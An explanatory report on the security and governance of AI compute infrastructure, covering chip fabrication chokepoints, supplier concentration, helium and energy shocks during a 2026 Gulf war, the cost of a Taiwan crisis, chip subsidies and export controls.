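# Security and Governance of AI Compute Infrastructure: Chip Fabrication, Large Clusters and Model Serving

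## The three layers of AI compute, and what makes one critical or vulnerable

AI compute infrastructure is the equipment needed to build and run artificial intelligence. It consists of factories that make specialised chips, data centres that join those chips into very large computers, and networks that carry a model's answers to its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, notes that "compute" can mean either the hardware or the number of calculations it performs. The compute stack is the whole chain, from raw materials to the service a user sees. The three layers that matter most here are chip fabrication, large clusters and model serving.

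A layer's criticality is how much harm follows if it stops working. Its vulnerability is how easily someone can steal from it, disrupt it, tamper with it or misuse it. A layer can score high on one and low on the other, so treating both simply as "security" leads to the wrong rules.

### From a silicon wafer to an answer

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) does a narrower job, mostly large matrix operations, and can do it more efficiently. Nvidia designs GPUs and pays a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on China wrote for Congress, calls this kind of company "fabless".

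Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a fabrication plant, or fab, machines use light to print the circuits of many chips onto each wafer, and other machines later cut the chips apart. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, to celebrate the first US-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Nvidia's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presents the wafer as a sign that Blackwell had reached volume production.

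That wafer alone could not run a model. A flagship Blackwell product contains two separate computing dies (pieces cut from a wafer) plus memory modules, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The modules are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed very close to the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging then joins the dies and the memory into one working part. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the cost of making a B200, one of the Blackwell models, by adding up the costs of the logic dies, the memory, the packaging, the units spoiled during packaging and the remaining parts of the module. Fabrication includes all of this, and a shortage of any one part holds up the rest. I-Connect007's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025) reported that the Arizona wafers also had to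 be shipped to Taiwan, because TSMC then did all of its packaging of the necessary type there.

Finished accelerators go into servers, and servers go into racks. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a market in which Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compete on whole racks as well as single chips. A cluster consists of many racks, with thousands or more accelerators wired together to work as one computer. The wiring matters as much as the chips because each accelerator handles a share of the work during training and must constantly exchange results with the others. A training cluster can draw hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026).

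Training produces a model. The developer feeds the model examples, and when it makes a wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Those strengths are the model weights. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. The final weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files and has enough hardware can run the model.

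Model serving, or inference, means running the trained model to answer requests. The developer loads the weights onto accelerators, often in several data centres. When a user types a question into an app, the app sends it to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. The serving software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The accelerators run the tokens through the weights to predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives the need to limit delay for waiting users as a reason to place serving near them. Training runs are much less tied to a location.

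Clusters and model serving are harder to separate from each other than either is from chip fabrication. Developers also run models inside their research clusters, and models now gain ability from extra computation at the time of use. The layers are therefore best understood as jobs that the infrastructure does, and one building may do two of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. The share of computing that goes to each is also uncertain. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that energy use has moved decisively towards inference, but also an August 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear.

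### Four questions about criticality

The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) defines criticality as importance to a mission, a function or the continuity of operations. Its sample sentence measures an asset's criticality by the number of people it serves, which is a useful start but leaves out how long a loss would last. CISA's *Executing a Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Approach* (2013), a US government guide for infrastructure owners, describes consequence as the level, duration and nature of a loss. An analyst can apply that description to a chip factory or an API by asking four questions.

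How critical a layer is depends partly on what stops when it fails. When a fab closes, the supply of new chips stops, but existing chips keep working. When a serving network fails, every product that calls it may fail too. CISA observes that companies, states and the federal government also each view criticality from their own position. An outage that seriously disrupts a small software firm may have no noticeable national effect, whereas critical-infrastructure status in the US requires "debilitating" national effects, the test that ARI (2026), an advocacy group, applies to the AI sector.

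*How soon does harm begin?* Stockpiles and installed equipment buy time. A chatbot has no stockpile of answers.

Replacing a factory takes years. According to USCC, Intel's Fab 62 in Arizona will be ready for production around 2028. The packaging company Amkor had just broken ground on its Arizona plant in October 2025, and I-Connect007 expected it to start operating in 2027 or 2028.

When a data centre fails, a rival's model may be able to do the same job if the rival has idle accelerators to run it on and does not depend on the same data centre. There may be no substitute for a chokepoint, which is a step with so few suppliers that losing one stops everything that depends on it.

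The four answers combine. As a rough sketch, let L be the loss per day when the thing is missing and nothing takes its place, s the share of that loss that substitutes prevent, T the number of days until repair or replacement, and B the number of days before harm begins. If T is longer than B, then

total harm ≈ L × (1 − s) × (T − B).

Suppose two hypothetical components have the same daily loss L and no substitutes. One fails at once and returns after two days, for a total loss of 2L. The other has a 200-day buffer and takes 1,000 days to replace, for a total of 800L. In real cases too, a harm that starts slowly can end up far larger than one that everybody notices immediately. This calculation is flawed in treating every day of loss as equal, since for a hospital the first hour may be the worst.

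### Four ways to be vulnerable

DHS's lexicon defines a vulnerability as a physical feature or operational attribute that leaves something open to exploitation or susceptible to a hazard. Four kinds of event matter for AI compute.

- Theft: someone copies model weights or chip designs, or carries off the chips themselves. Hardware varies a good deal here. Brookings notes that a standalone Nvidia H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.
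- Disruption: someone or something makes the infrastructure stop, for instance by cutting its power or flooding it with requests.
- Tampering: the infrastructure keeps running but gives wrong or attacker-controlled results, because someone has altered a chip, the training data or the model.
- Misuse: someone who has access, lawful or not, uses working infrastructure for harmful ends.

The list is close to the one that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses for attacks on generative AI. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: breaking availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy or enabling misuse. It defines the last two more narrowly than the list here does. Compromising privacy, in the summary by NIST's Vassilev, means learning about training data or model parameters, which covers stolen weights but not stolen GPUs. Misuse means getting around the restrictions that a system's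 owner has placed on it. That leaves out a customer who rents a cluster under a valid contract and trains a dangerous model on it, a case the list here has to include.

Distillation falls between theft and misuse. It trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student picks up the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. Without access to the weights, an outsider can also use a paid account to copy abilities the developer did not mean to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this at scale, according to USCC.

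### Risk, and why the two properties come apart

The standard account of risk puts these pieces together. DHS treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and CISA explains how analysts measure each of them for a deliberate attack. Threat is the likelihood that an adversary attempts the attack, given the adversary's intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. Consequence is the resulting loss. Multiplied together, they give an expected loss:

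risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × loss.

The multiplication is easy to get wrong because the factors may depend on one another. In a worked example, DHS supposes that guards fail to stop an attacker with probability 0.1 and that security equipment fails with probability 0.3. If the two failures are independent, the attacker gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Now suppose that a bribed guard switches the equipment off. The equipment then fails whenever the guards do, and the probability is 0.1, more than three times as high. DHS also notes that where human choice is involved, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. The more damage an attack would do, the more some adversaries will want to try it, so making a facility more important can increase the threat to it even if its security stays the same.

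Criticality covers only part of the loss in this formula, the harm from something stopping. Theft can do great harm without stopping anything, which is the main reason the two properties don't always coincide.

The loss of a chip factory, the theft of a model and the failure of a serving network differ in how quickly they cause harm and how long it lasts. The day after a fire at a fab, every accelerator already in a data centre still works and users notice nothing. The harm builds up over months, as planned clusters go without chips and worn-out hardware goes without replacements, and it lasts for the years it takes to build a new plant. When someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place and keeps answering questions. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that model extraction breaks confidentiality even when the system functions normally. By the four questions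 about criticality, nothing has stopped, yet a rival now holds the product of a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and no repair can make the weights secret again. Users feel a serving outage within seconds, but engineers may fix it within hours if the cause is faulty software. Physical damage takes longer to repair, as Amazon Web Services found in March 2026, when Iranian drone strikes on three of its Middle Eastern facilities caused structural, power and water damage.

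### What this means for rules

A highly critical layer needs spare capacity, second suppliers, backup sites and tested recovery plans so that it can keep running when something fails. Where model weights could be stolen, few people and machines should have access to them. Providers also need to know who their customers are and be able to refuse them, to limit misuse.

These remedies can conflict. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out defences that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. They would hold weights in isolated enclaves, confine each enclave to a single facility and physically limit the bandwidth at its boundary, so that an intruder could not get the weights out even after other defences failed. But an operator that has to keep a service running through a fire needs copies of the model at several sites, ready to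 take over. A provider that suspends accounts on suspicion will stop some abuse but will also occasionally cut off a legitimate business that depends on the service. To spot abuse, the provider has to examine requests that its customers may consider confidential, and any records it keeps could be stolen.

Rules made for one layer also do not transfer neatly to the next. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), compute governance has so far focused mostly on training because that was where capability came from. The paper lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement at the serving stage. It finds that commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but that coverage is weaker against capable, uncooperative adversaries and for models that people run on their own machines.

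Adversaries also adapt to the rules. DHS calls this threat shifting and gives the example of an attacker who finds barriers around one government building and may choose a neighbouring one without them. Similarly, a thief who cannot get the weights out of a cluster can open an account and try distillation, and a buyer who cannot import accelerators can try to rent them abroad. Blocking the first route still helps, because a detour takes time and money and may lead to a lesser prize. For example, a distilled model is usually weaker than the model it learned from.

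## How AI chips are made and where supply can stop

Fabrication, the first layer of the compute stack, requires design software, lithography machines, a logic fab, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging line. All of these depend on refined minerals and pure gases. A handful of companies or countries dominate each step, and only one company makes the lithography machines.

### The steps and their suppliers

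Engineers lay out and test a chip in electronic design automation (EDA) software before a factory makes it. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that three firms, Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, together hold more than 60% of that market. The same three supply 70% of the ready-made circuit blocks that designers license. Software makers develop EDA tools alongside the foundries' own design kits, so a rival would need the foundries' cooperation as well as good code, which would probably take years. If designers lost access to the existing tools, the effect would take a long time to reach data centres, because factories can keep making chips whose designs are already finished.

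Lithography machines print the circuits onto the wafer. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. Nikon and Canon, the other two major lithography firms, have no working EUV product. ASML relies on specialist suppliers, including a Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes optical parts and in which ASML owns a 24.9% stake. A newcomer would have to reproduce that supplier network as well as the machine, which would probably take many years. If ASML stopped shipping machines, planned fabs would be affected first, because existing fabs could keep using the machines they have for as long as spare parts and servicing lasted.

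TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. According to the OECD, TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of AI accelerators used its technology. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but Samsung is a distant second among foundries and Intel has struggled to keep pace. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* that a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months and that one advanced fab costs more than $10 billion. New fabs take years to build, and some never open. Intel, for example, cancelled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, Germany.

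Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make essentially all high-bandwidth memory. They design their chips and run their own fabs, so adding capacity requires building another large factory. Product generations have become shorter and customers such as Nvidia have ordered custom versions, so a buyer who loses one supplier may not be able to directly replace its modules with another's.

TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need. Packaging may be the easiest step to duplicate, since other companies already package simpler chips. Even so, Amkor's Arizona plant will take about two or three years to go from groundbreaking to production.

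A single country often dominates the supply of the raw materials for these steps. China produces 87% of the world's silicon metal, 79% of its tungsten and 99% of its primary gallium, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), which measures concentration across the whole stack. A new mine typically takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first output, and construction alone takes four or five years at a known deposit.

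Gallium supply could recover faster. Gallium has no ore of its own and occurs as a trace in bauxite, so producers recover it while refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment to those plants without opening a new mine. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield five times current gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all used to produce gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese material appeared. China dominates because its plants stayed open, and investment in plants elsewhere can change that.

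### Putting a number on concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) puts all these markets on one scale. If supplier i has a share sᵢ of the market, then

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ².

Squaring the market shares gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones. In advanced packaging, TSMC's 90% share contributes 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100 points. The remaining 10% adds almost nothing if many tiny firms share it and 100 points if one firm has it all. Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers that are grouped together in the data, so 8,100 is a lower bound.

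Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For packaging, that is 10,000 / 8,100, or about 1.2 suppliers. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which is equivalent to about 5.6 equal-sized suppliers.

As of July 2026, Akimitsu's measurements show much higher concentration in the physical inputs than in the services people use. The last column applies the division above.

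| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent equal suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design tools | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
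| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The low concentration figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from one day's usage on OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese developers' models accounted for about 66% of activity there in July 2026. OpenRouter's data excludes usage through model makers' own apps, so the true concentration could be much higher or lower.

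The table also counts suppliers inconsistently, treating China as one supplier of gallium but counting memory suppliers by company. Two of the three memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and a war or an energy crisis there could stop both at once. The published index and the 57% share imply that the two smaller firms hold about 21.5% each, so grouping the three companies by home country would raise the memory score from 4,174 to roughly 6,600.

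The paper gives no index for logic fabrication, only Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge fabrication. That figure comes from a 2021 report, published before TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona, so it may now be somewhat too high.

The index also does not measure how long it would take to replace a lost supply. Gallium scores higher than packaging, but a country with alumina refineries has a fairly clear way to replace lost gallium.

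### Why price is the smaller worry

A dominant supplier can raise its price, and one might expect that to be the main danger. For most materials in a chip it isn't. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the quantity of it in each unit. The input's share of cost is θ = px / C. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ.

The elasticity of unit cost with respect to an input's price equals that input's share of cost. A 1% rise in the input's price adds about 0.2% to the product's cost if the input makes up 20% of that cost, and about 0.001% if it makes up 0.1%.

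Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make, including $10 (0.1%) for a gas. If the price of the gas rises tenfold, the accelerator costs $10,090, an increase of 0.9%. This example holds quantities fixed because the elasticity formula describes only small changes. The 0.9% increase is therefore the worst case, since a manufacturer that managed to use less gas would pay less.

But if no gas is available, the $10,000 accelerator can't be made. The danger with this kind of input is losing the supply.

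Chipmakers also have some protection in a partial shortage, because the gas is a small share of their costs. They can pay several times the old price, while buyers for whom the gas is a major expense have to cut back. As long as some of it is for sale, the fabs will probably get it. An export ban is a much greater threat, because offering more money does not get a buyer an export licence.

The price of electricity matters more because electricity is the largest single operating cost of running a model, though it is still a small share of the total cost once hardware is included.

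### Minerals and earthquakes

China has already used this kind of leverage. It put gallium and germanium under export licensing in 2023, then banned their export to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for wider American chip controls. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to US military users continues, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

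China's mineral controls reportedly affected prices, diplomacy and investment, with no sign of a widespread halt in chipmaking. The Straits Times credits the controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Companies have announced gallium recovery projects in six countries since 2023. AI logic chips are mostly silicon. Gallium goes mainly into other kinds of chip, such as those for power conversion and radio, so a gallium cut-off would affect an AI server through the parts around the accelerator.

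Earthquakes have briefly stopped Taiwanese fabs. On 3 April 2024, the island's strongest earthquake in 25 years forced TSMC to evacuate some plants. TSMC said that more than 70% of its tools were working again within ten hours and that its EUV machines were undamaged. Another earthquake, in January 2025, ruined partly finished wafers, and TSMC put its losses at about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million). That is a minor cost for a company of its size, which suggests that moderate earthquakes threaten weeks of output at most. An earthquake that wrecked the buildings or the EUV machines would stop production for much longer, because the replacement times above would then apply.

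### Helium and energy in the 2026 Gulf war

The war between Iran, Israel and the United States put far more strain on the supply chain. Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, went offline on 2 March 2026 after Iranian strikes, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked the export route. Qatar had produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Fabs use helium to cool EUV machines and wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals, and they have no practical substitute for it.

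The places that make the most AI hardware depended heavily on gas from Qatar. South Korea got 64.7% of its imported helium there in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier.

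Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption from the helium shortage by the end of July, according to Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, although Tom's Hardware had described fabs in March as weeks away from being affected. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemist, Sophia Hayes, who had heard of no company closing a plant. SK Hynix had said there was almost no chance of an effect on its business. However, Polar Semiconductor, a smaller manufacturer in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted allocations.

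Stockpiles and American gas both helped. Using customs data, Wang (2026) found in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that the United States became the leading source of helium and other noble gases for all three Asian producers. US helium exports have risen 70% since the war began and spot prices have tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. This fits the cost-share argument, since tripling the price of helium barely changes the cost of an accelerator and chipmakers could therefore afford to outbid other users.

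The new arrangement is also vulnerable, because most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April (La Nación, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). The United States sold its federal helium reserve in 2024. Qatar expects full repairs at Ras Laffan to take at least three years. If the Wyoming facility failed before then, chipmakers might be unable to buy enough helium at any price.

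If helium ran short, AI chips would probably be the last to become scarce. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*, expected that a shortage could push chipmakers to favour high-margin AI chips over less profitable parts. Car and phone makers would then bear much of the shortfall.

Energy was the more urgent problem for Taiwan. Natural gas generated nearly 48% of its electricity in 2025, and about a third of its liquefied natural gas came from Qatar, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*. TSMC uses almost 10% of the island's electricity. Taiwan held only 11 days of gas in reserve, which is very little for factories whose wafers take months to finish and can be ruined by a sudden power cut.

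Taiwan bought replacement cargoes and avoided power cuts. Chuang's *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (2026) reported that domestic supply remained stable in late July, when the fighting had also reached the Red Sea, although the government brought forward its winter planning. That same month, Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that an interruption to Taiwan's energy could devastate the world economy. The economy ministry dismissed the concern, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

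Throughout the 2026 crisis, which Taiwan got through, ships could still reach the island, and Taiwan could buy from Australia and the United States. A blockade of Taiwan itself would stop those cargoes too, so although the ministry can point to 2026, that experience offers little reassurance about the case that worries Gelsinger.

### What losing Taiwan's output would cost

Published estimates of the cost of a Taiwan crisis range from under $2 trillion to more than $10 trillion, mainly because they are based on different scenarios and include different losses.

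A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics study estimates the cost of a war in which China invades Taiwan and the United States intervenes. The world economy would lose $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of output, in the first year, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Output would fall by 40% in Taiwan, 23% in South Korea, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) puts the cost to the European Union at $2 trillion.

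These numbers cover much more than chips. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, from January 2024, came to about $10 trillion. According to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, the economists combined lost semiconductor supply with new trade barriers and a shock to financial markets. They traced the chip losses using data on purchases between industries from 2018, before the AI boom. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* gives a more relevant figure from the same work. Industries that use chips as direct inputs account for 5.6% of world value added, or nearly $6 trillion. That is the amount exposed, and the actual loss would depend on how much those industries could still produce.

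A blockade without a wider war would cost less. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates the loss at $2.7 trillion, with world output down 2.8% in the first year, according to Vision of Humanity. Rhodium Group estimates that a blockade could cost companies that depend on Taiwanese chips as much as $1.6 trillion a year in revenue, a figure it calls rough and conservative. Rhodium's estimate leaves out knock-on effects and measures sales rather than economic output, so the difference between the two estimates means very little.

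None of the estimates isolates the effect on AI, but together they make it fairly clear that a war over Taiwan would be a general economic disaster, with the shortage of accelerators only one part of it. Cars, phones and industrial machinery are at least as strong a reason as AI to have a second source of advanced chips. Subsidies for new fabs, which the next section covers, would help protect all of these industries from a loss of supply.

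### How soon AI services would feel a halt

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 stopped car production lines around the world and, by estimates that Salkić and colleagues cite, cost the global economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A shortage would affect AI services more slowly, because installed accelerators keep working.

How soon a stoppage causes a shortage of accelerators depends first on which step stops. If packaging stops, finished accelerators run out quickly because few steps follow it. If the supply of raw wafers stops, wafers already inside the fabs can still become chips over the following months. If ASML stops delivering machines, existing fabs keep running, and the shortfall appears when new fabs fail to open. In each case, accelerators already in warehouses, on ships and in half-built data centres delay the shortage further.

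After that, the life of the installed chips matters. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI accelerators lose value quickly because more efficient generations replace them. Large cloud companies have typically written off their servers over about five or six years. Neither fact shows how long a chip physically works. If production stopped, no better generation would arrive, so operators would keep running hardware they had planned to retire, and its market value might well rise.

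If chip deliveries stopped, growing demand would cause a shortage long before hardware failures did. For example, a provider might have just enough accelerators for its customers when deliveries end. Suppose 5% of the accelerators fail each year and demand grows by 50% a year (both rates are invented for illustration). After one year, the provider has 95% of its original capacity and 150% of its original demand, so it can serve about 63% of what customers want. With no failures, it could serve 67%. Almost all of the shortfall comes from demand that the provider had expected to meet with new chips.

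Providers could stretch the fleet by moving accelerators from training to serving, using smaller models for easy requests and improving their software. They could also raise prices and tighten usage limits, which most users would notice first. A reasonable guess is that a complete halt in leading-edge production would cause no outages in the first weeks, clear scarcity within about six to twelve months and a real decline in service only after several years. Prices for rented accelerators would rise much sooner, probably on the day of the news.

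An interruption in chip supply would affect developers of new models before it affected their customers. A company that needed a much larger cluster for its next training run would have to postpone the run or take accelerators away from paying users.

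## Governing chip fabrication: more suppliers or tighter control

Governments have two goals for chip fabrication, and the policies that serve them conflict. They want chips to keep arriving if a disaster or a war cuts off Taiwan, so they pay companies to build factories elsewhere. They also want to keep the most advanced chips from rivals, which is easiest when very few companies can make them. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, for example, makes it easy to keep the machines from China but leaves every advanced chipmaker dependent on one company.

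### Why a narrow chain is easy to control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can control AI more effectively through compute than through data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. The concentrated supply chain makes chips easier to find, count and withhold, because a government has only a few companies to deal with. They also warn that this concentration may not last, and that controls give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains.

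A small calculation shows the conflict. Suppose a buyer could turn to any of n suppliers. Each has a chance q of being out of action in a given year and a chance c of obeying an order to refuse that buyer. If the suppliers are independent, then

P(no supplier is working) = qⁿ

P(every supplier refuses) = cⁿ.

If q = 0.1 and c = 0.9 (values invented for illustration), then with one supplier there is a 10% chance of a complete stop and a 90% chance that the refusal holds. With three suppliers, the chance of a complete stop falls to 0.1%, but the chance that the refusal holds also falls, to 73%.

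Much of this conflict disappears if the three factories belong to one company. Three TSMC fabs on three continents would follow the same decision about whom to serve, so the refusal would still hold 90% of the time, and no single earthquake could stop them all. One surviving fab could not replace the output of the other two, however, so the protection is weaker than the 0.1% figure implies. A TSMC fab in Arizona therefore reduces US control little or not at all, while a Chinese supply chain reduces it a lot.

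China's progress also shows which of the four properties last. Excludability is lost first, because customers of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, need no American permission. Detectability remains high. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia largely from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Counting chips has become harder, and to estimate Huawei's total output, Epoch AI had to model each of the company's sources of memory.

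### What the subsidies have bought

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for building and equipping factories. A separate tax credit for part of the cost of a plant rose from 25% to 35% in January 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積電美國廠獲利爆發 前三季大賺539億、年增逾10倍* (UDN). The European Chips Act of 2023 aims to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach that target. The European money will also do little for AI directly. For example, TSMC's subsidised joint venture in Dresden will make older kinds of chip, mainly for cars and industry.

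Arizona is the clearest success. TSMC's first fab there has been in commercial production since late 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the fab's key metrics were approaching those of advanced plants in Taiwan (Wang and Kuo, *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*). The Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$54 billion (about $1.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than ten times its profit in the same period of 2025, according to UDN. Over those nine months, TSMC also received NT$168 billion in government grants for its plants in the United States, Germany, Japan and China. The grants cover part of the cost of buildings and equipment, so it is unclear whether the Arizona fab would have covered its costs without them.

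| Arizona site | Position in late 2026 | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC fab 1 (4 nm) | In production | Already running |
| TSMC fab 2 | Built, tools going in | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC fab 3 | Under construction | Tools from September 2027 |
| Amkor packaging, phase 1 | Under construction | Production in 2027 or 2028 |
| Amkor packaging, phase 2 | Announced | Completion by the end of 2029 |

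The dates for TSMC's second and third fabs come from Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC has pledged a total of $265 billion for 12 American fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

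It is hard to say how much of this the subsidies caused. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act, and planned to spend $12 billion there. Its capital spending for 2026, $60 billion to $64 billion, exceeds the Act's entire funding. Wei attributes the expansion to demand from American customers, and the Commerce Department credits a trade deal signed in January 2026. The subsidies probably helped most at the beginning, when a fab in Arizona looked like a costly favour to Washington, and probably matter less now that Nvidia and others want as many wafers as they can get.

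TSMC's capacity is still concentrated in Taiwan, despite its expansion in Arizona. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* puts more than 90% of the company's capacity in Taiwan, and Observer reports that 13 of the nearly 20 plants it is now developing are there too. If the new plants raised total capacity by half, with 30% of the addition abroad, Taiwan's share would fall only from 90% to about 83%.

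The newest chips also come from Taiwan first. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use a 3-nanometre process, which the first Arizona fab does not offer. Rubin's successor, Feynman, should follow in 2028 on a 1.6-nanometre-class process.

Packaging remains the weakest part of the American chip supply chain. TSMC was still sending Arizona's wafers to Taiwan for packaging in December 2025, according to TrendForce (2025). In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging services from Amkor in Arizona. Amkor has since raised its planned investment there to about $12 billion because customers had already committed to more space than its first phase would provide. Until Amkor's packaging lines open, a blockade of Taiwan would leave Arizona with wafers that it could not readily turn into finished accelerators. Even then, they will need high-bandwidth memory, most of it from South Korea.

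A second source, meaning another company able to make the same part, would protect against trouble at TSMC itself. Moving a design to Samsung or Intel takes time because engineers have to rework it for a different process. Elon Musk's proposed Terafab would add a new American manufacturer. Musk aims for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits the schedule is very uncertain.

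Stockpiling finished accelerators would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million of them in 2026 and that a leading chip costs roughly $40,000. At that price, buying a tenth of that year's output would cost about $24 billion, nearly half the CHIPS Act budget, and the stock would lose value every year. Reserves make more sense for gases and minerals, which cost far less and do not become obsolete.

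### Cutting off tools, memory and foundries

The main American controls, introduced in October 2022, require a licence to send China certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them. For logic chips, they cover plants that use modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Memory chips have separate limits. Regulators refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants by default and decide case by case for foreign-owned plants in China. The rules also limit what American citizens and residents may do for advanced Chinese plants, and they cover some goods made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other leading toolmakers, added controls in 2023, and the United States extended its own to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

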